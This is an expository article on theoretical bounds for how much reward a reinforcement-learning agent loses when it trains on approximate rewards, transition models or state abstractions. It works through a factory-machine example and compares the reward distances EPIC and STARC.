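# Value-loss bounds when reinforcement learning uses approximate rewards or state abstractions

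## What is approximated, and what counts as value loss?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that makes a sequence of decisions) learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. It often trains on a simplified copy of the task it will have to perform. The designer may have rounded the rewards or learned them from examples, estimated the effects of each action from limited data, or treated thousands of different situations as one because the full list would not fit in memory. The agent works out the best behaviour for the copy and then uses it on the original. Value-loss bounds are theorems that give an upper limit on how much reward the agent can lose as a result.

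### The task, the policy and its value

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, probabilities for the next state, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

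Take a factory machine that is either Good or Worn. Each day the operator runs it or repairs it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | run | 1 | Good with probability 0.9, Worn with probability 0.1 |
| Good | repair | 0 | Good |
| Worn | run | 0.8 | Worn |
| Worn | repair | 0 | Good |

Let γ be 0.9, so that tomorrow's reward counts for 0.9 of today's and the next day's for 0.81. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state (or a probability to each action). Two policies are of interest here. Both run a Good machine, but one repairs the machine as soon as it is Worn and the other never repairs it. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns from there:

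V^π(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 throughout. RL Theory's *Introductions*, the opening notes of a University of Alberta course, uses the same range, without loss of generality when states and actions are finite, because rewards can be shifted and rescaled. Some authors instead let rewards run up to a maximum R_MAX, as Jiang and Xie (2025) do in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. Dividing their rewards and values by R_MAX converts them to the scale used here.

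With rewards capped at 1, no policy can earn more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This maximum is called V_MAX, and it is 10 for the machine, where γ = 0.9. The same number is also called the effective horizon, because the discounted weights add up to the weight of that many steps counted in full. The effective horizon is ten days for the machine and would be a hundred at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond it still count, and at γ = 0.99 those after the hundredth step carry about 37% of the total weight. The Alberta notes also give a stricter definition, the number of steps after which all remaining rewards are together worth less than some chosen amount. For γ = 0.99 and an amount of 1 (a single full reward), that takes about 460 steps. The lecturers acknowledge that a discounted sum may misdescribe what somebody wants from a real task, but they keep it because the mathematics is simple and many of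 the results carry over to other objectives.

### The Bellman equation, and why it shrinks errors

Nobody has to add up an infinite series to find a value. The value of a state is today's reward plus γ times the average value of tomorrow's state, and this relation is the Bellman equation. For the policy that repairs a Worn machine it gives two equations in two unknowns:

V(Good) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V(Good) + 0.1 × V(Worn))

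V(Worn) = 0 + 0.9 × V(Good)

The solution is 9.17 from Good and 8.26 from Worn. Never repairing gives 9.05 from Good and 8.00 from Worn, where the machine earns 0.8 a day forever. Repairing is better from both states and is the optimal policy.

A second version of the equation concerns the optimal action value Q*, which is the value of taking a given action now and acting optimally ever after:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average over next states s′ of the largest Q*(s′, a′))

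In the Worn state, Q* is 8.257 for repairing and 0.8 + 0.9 × 8.257 = 8.231 for running. The gap of 0.026 is the value lost by putting the repair off by one day.

Suppose we put inaccurate estimates of Q* into the right-hand side of this equation. The reward term is still exact, so the errors enter only through the next-day term. There, the highest estimated value across actions differs from the true highest value by at most the largest single error in the estimates. Averaging over next states can't make the largest error any larger, and γ then multiplies the result. The largest error after one pass is therefore at most γ times the largest error before it. This property is called contraction, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) proves it in a few lines the same way.

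In the machine example, the largest error is 9.17 when every entry starts at zero. One pass replaces the zeros with the day's rewards and reduces the largest error to 8.26, exactly nine tenths of what it was. After 22 passes it is below a tenth of the starting error. Contraction also explains why a small error e made afresh at every step does not grow without limit, because the total is e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1−γ).

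### Evaluation error and value loss

Suppose the operator's records overstate what a Worn machine produces, so that the approximate task pays 0.9 for running it where the true task pays 0.8. Everything else is correct. The reward error ε_R, the largest difference between true and approximate reward over all states and actions, is then 0.1. Starting from Worn, the two policies have these values:

| Policy | Value in the true task | Value in the approximate task |
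|---|---|---|
| Repair when Worn | 8.26 | 8.26 |
| Never repair | 8.00 | 9.00 |

The never-repair policy is worth 9 in the approximate task and 8 in the true one. This difference of 1 is an evaluation error, the gap between one policy's values in the two tasks. An agent that trains on the approximate task will prefer never repairing, because 9.00 is higher than the alternative's 8.26. On the real machine it then earns 8.00, while the best policy would have earned 8.26. This difference of 0.26 is the value loss, the gap between two policies' values in the true task.

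Evaluation error and value loss can differ greatly, though they are easy to confuse. If the records had been off by the same amount in the other direction, with 0.7 in place of 0.8, the never-repair policy would still have had an evaluation error of 1. But the agent would have correctly repaired the machine, so its value loss would have been zero.

Still, evaluation error does put a limit on value loss. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard argument. Write π* for the policy that is optimal in the true task, π̂ for the one that is optimal in the approximate task, and V and V̂ for values in the two tasks. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

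V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the approximate task. The outer two are evaluation errors, one for each policy. So the value loss is at most twice the largest evaluation error. For the machine, the three brackets are 0, −0.74 and 1.00, which sum to the value loss, 0.26.

*Foundations for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2024) also derives an exact form of value loss, under the name shortfall. The loss at each step is the difference in Q* between the best action and the chosen one. The discounted sum of these losses over the states the policy visits equals the total value loss. For example, leaving a Worn machine unrepaired loses 0.0257 a day, which adds up to 0.257 over an effective horizon of ten days.

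### Three ways to simplify a task

An approximate reward, as in the misread records, is the simplest case because the state transitions are still exact.

An approximate transition model has the wrong probabilities for the next state, usually because the agent has to estimate them from finite data, as Lobel and Parr note. Suppose the operator has records of 20 days on which a Good machine ran, and it wore out on 4 of them. The estimated chance of wear is 0.2, but the true chance is 0.1. The L1 distance between the true and estimated distributions is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states, here |0.9 − 0.8| + |0.1 − 0.2| = 0.2. The transition error ε_T is the largest such distance over all states and actions. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no outcome in common, and half of it is the share of probability that the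 model assigns to the wrong outcomes. In this example, the error is enough to make the agent stop repairing even if every reward is right, because a repaired machine seems to wear out twice as fast as it does and the repair policy seems worth only 7.63 from Worn.

The third simplification is to merge states. A task described by 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million states, and each further feature doubles the number. A state abstraction maps several original states (ground states) to one abstract state. Van Roy's example is a service station whose agent looks only at the length of the queue to choose between fast, costly service and slow, free service. Arrivals may depend on the station's reputation, and therefore on how long people waited last week, but the agent treats all histories that end in the same queue length as the same. Van Roy expects such an agent to do well, though perhaps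 not optimally.

Merging states disturbs both rewards and transitions. Suppose the machine has a third state, Broken, which gives zero reward and lasts forever. A Worn machine breaks with probability 0.1 on each day that it runs, and a Good machine never breaks. If Good and Worn are merged into a single abstract state, Working, that state needs one reward for running, although the true rewards are 1 for Good and 0.8 for Worn, and one probability of breaking. Averaging gives a reward of 0.9 and a breaking probability of 0.05. For both ground states, the reward is then off by 0.1, and so is the distribution over Working and Broken, in L1 distance. Equal weights are also arbitrary, because the right weights depend on how much of its time the machine spends Worn, which depends on the policy.

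Repair also has no benefit in the abstract task, where it leaves a Working machine Working and earns nothing, so the best abstract policy never repairs. The lifted policy applies this abstract policy to the real machine by taking, in each ground state, the action chosen for the corresponding abstract state. It therefore runs the machine until the machine breaks. Starting from Worn, the lifted policy is worth 4.21, while repairing is worth 8.26.

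Some states can be merged without any loss of value. In the safest kind of merge, called bisimulation, grouped states have identical rewards and identical probabilities of leading to each abstract state, according to lecture slides by Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Approximate abstraction relaxes this condition by requiring only that the rewards and probabilities be similar.

### Worst-case error and average error

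Both ε_R and ε_T are uniform, or worst-case, errors. One bad entry in a table of a million determines the error for the whole table, even if the agent never visits it. An average error weights each entry by how often it comes up. The natural weights are given by the occupancy measure of the policy in question, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. Starting from Good in the original two-state task, the never-repair policy spends 53% of its discounted time running a Good machine and 47% running a Worn one.

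Value is the effective horizon times the average reward under these weights, here 10 × (0.526 × 1 + 0.474 × 0.8) = 9.05. Reward errors are averaged with the same weights. If the only mistake is the extra 0.1 for running a Worn machine, the average error is 0.047 and the evaluation error from Good is ten times that, 0.47. The bound based on a uniform error of 0.1 would be 1. More generally, Jiang and Xie prove that the error in any estimate of a policy's value is exactly the effective horizon times the average Bellman error (the amount by which the estimated values fail to satisfy the Bellman equation), weighted by the policy's own occupancy measure.

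The data usually come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. If the operator has always repaired a Worn machine at once, the records contain no day on which a Worn machine ran. Any guess about the reward for running one fits the records perfectly, so the average error on the records is zero even though the evaluation error of the never-repair policy could be large. Jiang and Xie measure how well the data cover a policy by the largest ratio between the policy's occupancy of a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. If 5% of the records show a Worn machine running and the other 95% a Good one, the ratio is 0.474/0.05, or about 9.5, and the average error under the policy can be up to 9.5 times the average error on the data. A bound based on uniform error needs no coverage condition and holds for every policy from every starting state. However, Jiang and Xie point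 out that a learner in a large state space usually cannot guarantee a small uniform error, since fitting to data only controls an average.

### Tight, loose and vacuous bounds

A bound is tight when some task reaches it exactly. In the machine's task, rewards that are off by at most 0.1 can change a policy's value by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the value of the never-repair policy, started from Worn, changes by exactly 1. Lowering this bound would therefore require assuming more about the task. A bound is loose when it is larger than any error that can occur. Lobel and Parr show that the usual form of the simulation lemma, the standard bound on evaluation error when the transitions are also wrong, is loose, and that it becomes vacuous, meaning at or above V_MAX, for discount factors close to 1. For example, a guarantee that some policy for the machine loses no more than 12 holds for every policy,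 because none can lose more than 10.

A bound is tight if at least one task in the family reaches it, so the loss in a particular task can still be well below it. For the misread reward, doubling the evaluation bound of 1 gives a value-loss bound of 2, but the machine loses 0.26.

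## How much can be lost when every reward is slightly wrong?

Suppose the approximate task has exact transitions, but each reward is off by at most ε_R. The operator's misread records were a mild case, with only one wrong entry. In general, every entry may be wrong, some too high and some too low, and a bound must hold for the worst pattern of errors.

### The error in one policy's value

A policy passes through the same states with the same probabilities in both tasks, because the transitions are the same. Only the payments differ. The difference is at most ε_R on today's step, at most γε_R on tomorrow's after discounting, and so on, so the policy's two values differ by at most

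ε_R + γε_R + γ²ε_R + … = ε_R/(1−γ)

The Bellman equation gives the same result. If D is the largest difference between the two values over all states, the immediate reward contributes at most ε_R to it and later rewards contribute at most γD, so D ≤ ε_R + γD and therefore D ≤ ε_R/(1−γ). *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a recursion of this kind for tasks with infinitely many states, with an extra term for wrong transitions that is zero here. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the number of states. With ε_R = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, a policy's value can be off by up to 5, on a scale where V_MAX is 100.

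### From evaluation error to value loss

The agent adopts π̂, the best policy for the approximate rewards, instead of π*, the best policy for the true rewards. By Lobel and Parr's add-and-subtract argument, the value loss of π̂ is at most 2ε_R/(1−γ), twice the largest evaluation error. The factor of 2 arises because the approximate rewards may be too low along the path of π* and too high along the path of π̂.

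A little more bookkeeping improves the bound. Let e be the approximate reward minus the true one, for each state and action. The difference V̂(π) − V(π) is the effective horizon times the average of e over the steps that π takes, weighted by its occupancy measure. Substituting this for the two evaluation errors in Lobel and Parr's argument gives an exact equation:

value loss = (average e under π̂ − average e under π*)/(1−γ) − (V̂(π̂) − V̂(π*))

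Both averages lie between min e and max e, and the last bracket can't be negative, so the value loss is at most (max e − min e)/(1−γ). The difference max e − min e is never more than 2ε_R and is often less. For the misread machine, one entry is 0.1 too high and the others are right, so the difference is 0.1 while 2ε_R is 0.2, and the bound on the loss falls from 2 to 1. Because the last bracket can only lower the loss, the loss can reach the bound only if the best policy and the chosen one tie in the approximate task.

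If every reward is 0.1 too high, the range of the errors is zero and so is the loss, although 2ε_R/(1−γ) would be 20 at γ = 0.99. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, get the same improvement in another way. They work with costs, which only reverses the sign. Before comparing the two tasks, they add a constant to the true costs, and they also allow a positive rescaling. Neither change affects which policy is best, so they can choose the constant that gives the smallest bound. That constant centres the errors around zero, so the largest error is half the range, and doubling it gives the range again.

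The proof gets a tighter bound by comparing whole policies than it would by starting from the optimal action values. Reward errors of ε_R shift those values by at most ε_R/(1−γ), and the online notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* prove that an agent that picks the action with the highest value in an estimated table loses at most 2/(1−γ) times the table's largest error. Chaining the two results gives 2ε_R/(1−γ)². With ε_R = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 that is 1000, ten times V_MAX, while comparing policies directly gives 10. Both bounds are correct, but the chained one is looser because the theorem about tables has to cover arbitrary errors, which could mislead the agent at every step. The errors in a table computed from slightly wrong rewards are more constrained, because the table is the exact solution of a task that differs from the true one only in its rewards.

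### A task that reaches the bound

Lobel and Parr show that their evaluation bound is tight. This doesn't by itself make the value-loss bound tight, because its factor of two is needed only when evaluation errors of opposite sign occur together, which can happen with just one state and two actions.

| Action | True reward | Approximate reward | True value if repeated forever, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
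| A | 0.55 | 0.5 | 55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.5 | 45 |

Here ε_R is 0.05. In the approximate task both actions are worth 50, so always taking B is optimal there. In the true task that policy loses 10 out of a possible 100, which equals 2ε_R/(1−γ). The range bound is also 10, because the errors run from −0.05 to +0.05.

The example depends on the agent breaking a tie in favor of the worse action, but a slight change removes the tie. If the approximate rewards are 0.4999 for A and 0.5001 for B, the agent has to choose B and still loses 10, while ε_R rises to 0.0501 and the bound to 10.02. Without ties, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the bound but never equal to it.

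For most tasks the bound is far above the actual loss, partly because ε_R may come from states that rarely occur. Bozkurt and colleagues simulate a shop that can hold up to 500 units of stock. Holding a unit costs 4.0 per period and the approximate model uses 3.8, so the error is 100 per period when the warehouse is full. But the policy that is optimal in the approximate model soon keeps the stock between −8 (a backlog of orders) and 2, where the error in the holding cost is at most 0.4. The worst-case error is therefore 250 times the largest error in that range. To address this, Bozkurt and colleagues divide the errors by a weight that grows with the stock or the backlog. In a test where the model also has the wrong demand, this gives a much tighter bound than the unweighted one for stock levels between −10 and 10.

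### Rounded rewards

Designers often use coarse rewards on purpose, such as a rating out of five. If they round each true reward to the nearest multiple of δ, no reward moves by more than δ/2, so the value loss is at most δ/(1−γ), or δ times V_MAX. This fraction of V_MAX doesn't depend on the discount factor. With five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), δ is 0.25, so the loss is at most 25 out of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 250 out of 1000 at γ = 0.999. With 101 levels, the loss is at most 1% of V_MAX.

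Rounding down gives the same guarantee, but only if the bound is calculated from the range of the errors. Rounding down lowers each reward by between 0 and δ, so ε_R can be almost δ, and the cruder formula would give a bound twice as large. When rewards are rounded to the nearest tenth, the loss can come close to the limit. For example, true rewards of 0.549 and 0.451 both become 0.5, and an agent that settles on the wrong action loses 9.8% of V_MAX.

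With only two reward levels, 0 and 1, δ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Whether a large loss is possible depends on how the designer rounds. If the approximate reward is 1 only for complete success, actions worth 0.99 and 0 both get 0, and an agent that picks one at random and sticks with it may lose 99% of V_MAX.

Rounding at 0.5 has a smaller worst-case loss than the general bound allows. Suppose the best policy gets an approximate reward of 1 on a discounted share p of its steps. The true reward is at most 1 on those steps and at most 0.5 on the others, so the policy's true average is at most 0.5 + 0.5p. The agent's policy is optimal in the approximate task, so it gets an approximate reward of 1 on at least the same share of its steps. The true reward on each of those steps is at least 0.5, so the agent's true average is at least 0.5p. The two averages therefore differ by at most 0.5, which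 limits the loss to half of V_MAX.

### A single payment

Many tasks give far less than the full reward at most steps, so a loss of 1% of V_MAX can be large relative to what any policy can earn. For example, if a task gives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 at every other step, no policy can earn more than 1. The bound 2ε_R/(1−γ) reaches 1 when ε_R = (1−γ)/2. At that point it no longer rules out any possible loss on this task, even though 1 is still far below V_MAX. This happens at a reward error of 0.005 when γ = 0.99, and 0.0005 when γ = 0.999.

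Errors of this size can make the agent lose the whole reward. Suppose it could finish the job today for a reward of 1, but a learned reward function gives 0.011 instead of 0 for each day of idling. At γ = 0.99, idling forever seems to be worth 1.1, so the agent never finishes. If the errors can go both ways, 0.005 is enough to make idling look as good as finishing. Adding 0.005 to every idle day makes idling look worth 0.5, and subtracting 0.005 from the finishing day and every day afterwards lowers the apparent value of finishing to 0.5 as well. The harm comes from small errors adding up over many steps whose true reward is 0. Rounding rewards to tenths would do no harm here, since 0 and 1 are already multiples of a tenth.

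*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes the tasks to which this applies. With finitely many states and actions, the largest optimal value stays bounded as γ approaches 1 only if the non-zero rewards eventually stop under every policy. In any such task, the bound for a fixed ε_R eventually exceeds the total reward available as γ approaches 1. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, remark that reward error is not severe compared with error in the transition model, whose contribution grows with the square of the effective horizon. That is true of the two terms in the bound, but in a task that gives a reward only once, the reward term alone can still exceed the total reward available.

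### Episodes with a fixed number of steps

Many tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, H, and count all rewards equally. Each step then adds at most ε_R to the evaluation error, so the evaluation error is at most Hε_R and the value loss at most 2Hε_R. Over 200 steps with ε_R = 0.05, the value loss is at most 20 out of a possible 200, or 10% again.

If the only reward is a score at the end, and the approximate task also gives no reward before then, the sum has one term. The loss is then at most 2ε_R, or 0.1 with the same error, whether the episode has 20 steps or 2000. The error is multiplied by the number of rewards that can be wrong, so the number of steps matters only if it changes that number. For the job with a single payment, this suggests setting the reward to exactly zero on all other days and estimating only the payment. An error of ε_R then causes a loss of at most 2ε_R, whereas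 the general bound at γ = 0.99 is 200ε_R.

Whether a constant shift is harmless also depends on how episodes end. When every episode has H steps, a shift of c adds Hc to each policy's total and leaves their ranking unchanged. When the episode ends as soon as the agent finishes, a positive shift rewards delay. At γ = 0.99, an extra 0.02 a day that stops on completion gives idling forever a value of 2, against 1.02 for finishing at once. The shift is harmless only if it continues after the job is over. If the task goes on forever without discounting, a constant shift makes the values infinite, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) warn in a footnote to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

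### When the best policy survives the errors

Small reward errors often cause no loss, because the agent still picks optimal actions. If the rewards change by at most ε_R, the contraction argument shows that no entry of Q* changes by more than ε_R/(1−γ). The value of the best action in a state may fall by that much, and the value of a worse one may rise by as much. The agent's policy is therefore still optimal if the best action's value exceeds that of every non-optimal action by more than 2ε_R/(1−γ) in every state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves this in an equivalent form, with ε_R below (1−γ)/2 times the smallest such gap.

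In the factory, the smallest gap is 0.0257, between repairing a Worn machine and running it for another day. At γ = 0.9, the condition requires a reward error below 0.0013. Yet the operator can overstate the reward for running a Worn machine by up to 0.0257 before the agent's policy changes. Even when all the reward entries have errors in the worst combination, the two policies don't tie until ε_R reaches 0.0128, ten times the condition's limit.

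How much the condition exaggerates depends on whether the agent can reverse its decision. For example, an agent could choose between 0.55 and 0.45 every day, or choose once between two jobs that pay 0.55 and 0.45 a day and that it can never leave.

| Task | Smallest gap in Q* | Condition rules out loss for ε_R below | Smallest ε_R at which a loss is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machine, γ = 0.9 | 0.0257 | 0.0013 | 0.0128 |
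| Daily choice, γ = 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Choice for life, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The condition is exact for the choice for life but a hundred times too strict for the daily choice. A proof in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain why. It splits the largest gap that a changed model can overturn into a part for today and a part for the future. When only the rewards are wrong, these parts are 2ε_R and 2γε_R/(1−γ), or 2ε_R and 198ε_R at γ = 0.99. In the daily choice, the future is the same whichever action the agent takes today, so errors in later rewards affect both actions equally and cancel. That leaves only the 2ε_R, which can't overturn a gap of 0.1 until ε_R reaches 0.05. After a choice for life, the later rewards come from two different jobs, so errors can reduce the better job's apparent advantage by the full 200ε_R.

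The value-loss bound gives a less strict condition. The agent can't adopt a policy that loses more than 2ε_R/(1−γ) from some state, so if every policy except the optimal one loses more than that from some state, the agent must adopt the optimal policy and the loss is zero. In the factory, never repairing loses 0.257 from Worn and the other alternatives lose far more, which gives the correct threshold of 0.0128 for ε_R. However, this condition requires comparing whole policies, and a task with 20 states and two actions has more than a million of them, whereas the gap condition needs only one table of action values.

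Some tasks have little or no gap. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* creates one by adding a random amount between 0 and ω to every reward, which breaks ties and changes any policy's value by at most ω/(1−γ). For 1000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.01, this guarantees a gap of only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with 95% probability. That is enough for the proof, which only needs some gap, but too small to protect the policy against any reward error that occurs in practice.

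The gap also cannot be very large where mistakes are reversible. The 2019 paper on Blackwell optimality quotes a cap on the gap for states that an agent can reach from one another within D steps on average. After a bad action, the agent can return to where it was and act optimally from then on, so it is delayed by at most about D + 1 steps and loses at most a share 1 − γ^(D+1) of the largest optimal value. For D = 5, the cap is about 5.9 at γ = 0.99 and 6.0 at γ = 0.999, even if the optimal policy earns a full reward at every step. But the gap required for a given reward error is ten times larger at γ = 0.999, so the largest reward error that can satisfy the condition falls from 0.029 to 0.003.

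## Which reward errors change the learned policy?

A small uniform error is sufficient but not necessary for a small loss. Suppose the factory operator records every reward at half its true value. The errors run from −0.5 to 0, so the range bound from the previous section permits a loss of half of V_MAX, or 5 for the machine. But multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the agent loses nothing.

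### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described a much larger family of harmless changes in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. Each step then earns an extra payment, equal to the discounted potential of the state it leads to minus the potential of the state it leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the extra payments add up to

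(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, the potentials between the first and last cancel, leaving γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the potentials are bounded, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and cannot change which one is best.

For the machine, take Φ(Good) = 10 and Φ(Worn) = 0. Repairing a Worn machine now earns 9 instead of 0. Running a Good one earns 0 if it stays Good and −9 if it wears out, or −0.9 on average. No policy can earn more than 10 on the original task, but the errors range from −1.9 to 9, which gives a range bound of 109. The two policies are still worth 8.26 and 8.00 from Worn, and their values from Good both fall by exactly 10.

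Adding a constant c to every reward is also shaping, with potential −c/(1−γ) everywhere. This explains why a constant shift can do harm when finishing a job ends the episode. If the episode stops at step T, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) remains in the return, and its value depends on when the agent finishes. Shaping remains safe in such tasks if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end.

Gleave and colleagues note the 1999 paper's converse result that any other addition to the rewards will, for some reward function and some transition probabilities, make all the previously optimal policies suboptimal. When the task's transitions are known, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also allow changes that move reward between the possible next states without altering the average. For example, if a running machine wears out one time in ten, the operator could pay 10 when it wears out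 and nothing when it stays Good, and the average would still be 1. They cite a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies of a task identically if and only if they differ by shaping, positive rescaling and this kind of redistribution.

### Where the two policies spend their time

To see which of the remaining errors matter, take the previous section's exact equation for the value loss and leave out its last bracket, which can only lower the loss. With d*(s, a) for the occupancy measure of the best policy, d̂(s, a) for that of the agent's policy and e for the approximate reward minus the true one, this gives

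value loss ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × sum over (s, a) of (d̂(s, a) − d*(s, a)) × e(s, a)

An error in the reward for a state and action matters in proportion to the difference between the time the agent's policy spends there and the time the best policy does. Overstated rewards do harm where the agent's policy spends more time than the best policy, and understated rewards do harm where it spends less.

For the machine, started from Worn, the discounted number of days that each policy spends on each entry is as follows.

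| State and action | Repair when Worn | Never repair | Weight of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run | 8.26 | 0 | −8.26 |
| Good, repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn, run | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Worn, repair | 1.74 | 0 | −1.74 |

The weighted sum of the errors is the total advantage they give to never repairing. The agent stops repairing when this sum exceeds 0.257, the true advantage of repairing. An error in a single entry is enough if it overstates the reward for running a Worn machine by 0.026, understates the reward for running a Good one by 0.031, or understates the reward for repairing a Worn one by 0.147. The weights add up to zero, so an error common to all entries cancels. The shaping errors also cancel, because 8.26 × 1.9 equals 1.74 × 9.

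For these two policies, the weight for repairing a Good machine is zero because neither policy ever does it. But if the operator overstates the reward for this repair by more than 0.92, the agent chooses a third policy, which repairs every day, and the weights must be recalculated.

A reward error that has no effect on the policy can also start to affect it when the task changes. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that wrongly ranks C above B. The agent still goes to A, so testing its behaviour doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

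### The EPIC distance

Designers often want to know how far a learned reward is from the true one before they train anything on it. Gleave and colleagues propose the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance for this purpose. Its calculation begins by replacing each reward function with a standard version from which any shaping has gone:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

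S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from distributions the designer chooses. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s by 1. This lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term with γR(s′, A, S′) likewise cancels changes in the potential of s′, and the last term removes constant shifts.

The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen coverage distribution of transitions. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant does not change ρ. The EPIC distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

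Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent with the optimal policy for the approximate reward loses at most

16K × ‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance)/(1−γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards. K is the largest ratio between the probability that either policy makes a particular transition at some time step and that transition's share of the coverage distribution. Take the misread machine, with 0.9 recorded for running it when Worn, and give all eight combinations of state, action and next state equal weight. The EPIC distance is 0.039 and K is 8. With the root-mean-square reward of 0.64 as the norm, the bound is about 32. This is vacuous, whereas the range bound for the same error is 1. EPIC's bound has the advantage only when the approximate reward also contains a lot of shaping, since it would still be 32 after shaping with any potential, however large.

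### STARC metrics, and why a lower bound matters

Skalse and colleagues instead measure the loss relative to the range between the best and worst policies' values, because a loss of 1 is serious if that range is only 1.1. They call a distance between rewards "sound" if there is a constant U such that, whenever the approximate reward ranks policy A at least as high as policy B, switching from B to A reduces true reward by at most U × range × distance. This bound covers every pair of policies, including any that an agent might pass through during training.

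Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics remove redistribution as well as shaping. One way of doing this starts from any fixed policy π and computes

c(R)(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s)

which is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Dividing the resulting table by its overall size removes the scale. The STARC metric is then an ordinary distance between the two tables.

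If π always runs the machine, the entries for running are zero and only two numbers remain. Under the true rewards they are −0.905 for repairing a Good machine and +0.147 for repairing a Worn one. Under the misread rewards they are −0.953 and −0.426, and the second number's change of sign makes the agent stop repairing. When each pair is divided by its length, the two are 0.57 apart on a scale from 0 to 2. A reward function for the machine has eight entries, but only the direction of this pair affects the ranking of policies. In a task with |S| states and |A| actions, |S|(|A|−1) numbers remain before scaling.

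The following comparisons use the same machine, with equal weights throughout.

| Reward functions compared | Effect on the agent | EPIC distance (0 to 1) | STARC distance (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and shaped with Φ(Good) = 10, then averaged over next states | None | 0.87 | 0 |
| True, and 0.9 for running a Worn machine | Loses 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| True, and 0.7 for running a Worn machine | None | 0.04 | 0.53 |
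| 1% of the true rewards, and the same with signs reversed, both with a reward of 1 for an impossible event | Adopts the worst policy | 0.01 | 2 |

The last row is a small version of the proof by Skalse and colleagues that EPIC is not sound. They start with a reward function and its negative, so that the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Then they shrink both and add the same large redistribution term, which doesn't change any policy's value. Here that term is a reward of 1 for repairing a Worn machine and finding it still Worn, which never happens. The two functions now look almost identical, and shrinking the real rewards further brings the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero, while the loss remains 100% of the gap in value between the best and worst policies. EPIC's own bound still holds because it is proportional to ‖R‖₂, which the impossible reward keeps large even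 though the real rewards are tiny.

Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC metrics are sound. They put both reward functions in standard form, apply the uniform bound ε_R/(1−γ) to each policy's value, and double it, as in the previous section. They then convert the result back to the original scale.

The first row of the table shows the opposite error. The shaped rewards are harmless, but a designer who relied on EPIC would probably reject them because their distance is large. It is large because averaging over next states also assigns a reward of 9 to the impossible event. An upper bound on the loss can't rule out such false alarms, so Skalse and colleagues also require a lower bound. For some constant L, there must always be two policies that the approximate reward ties or ranks in the wrong order, and whose true values differ by at least L × range × distance. They prove this for every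 STARC metric. They also prove that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so only the constants can still be improved.

Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on value loss for all environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same value and no reward error causes any loss. STARC metrics avoid this problem because each is defined for one set of transitions. EPIC was designed not to depend on transitions, since an event that is impossible in training may be possible after deployment. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can compute the metric with the new environment's transitions, although this requires access to that environment.

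The proofs show that U and L exist for each environment, but a STARC distance of 0.57 does not translate directly into an amount of lost reward. The lower bound also applies to some pair of policies, which may not include the one the agent adopts. In the third row, the operator understates the reward for running a Worn machine. The distance is almost as large as in the second row, but the agent still repairs the machine and loses no reward.

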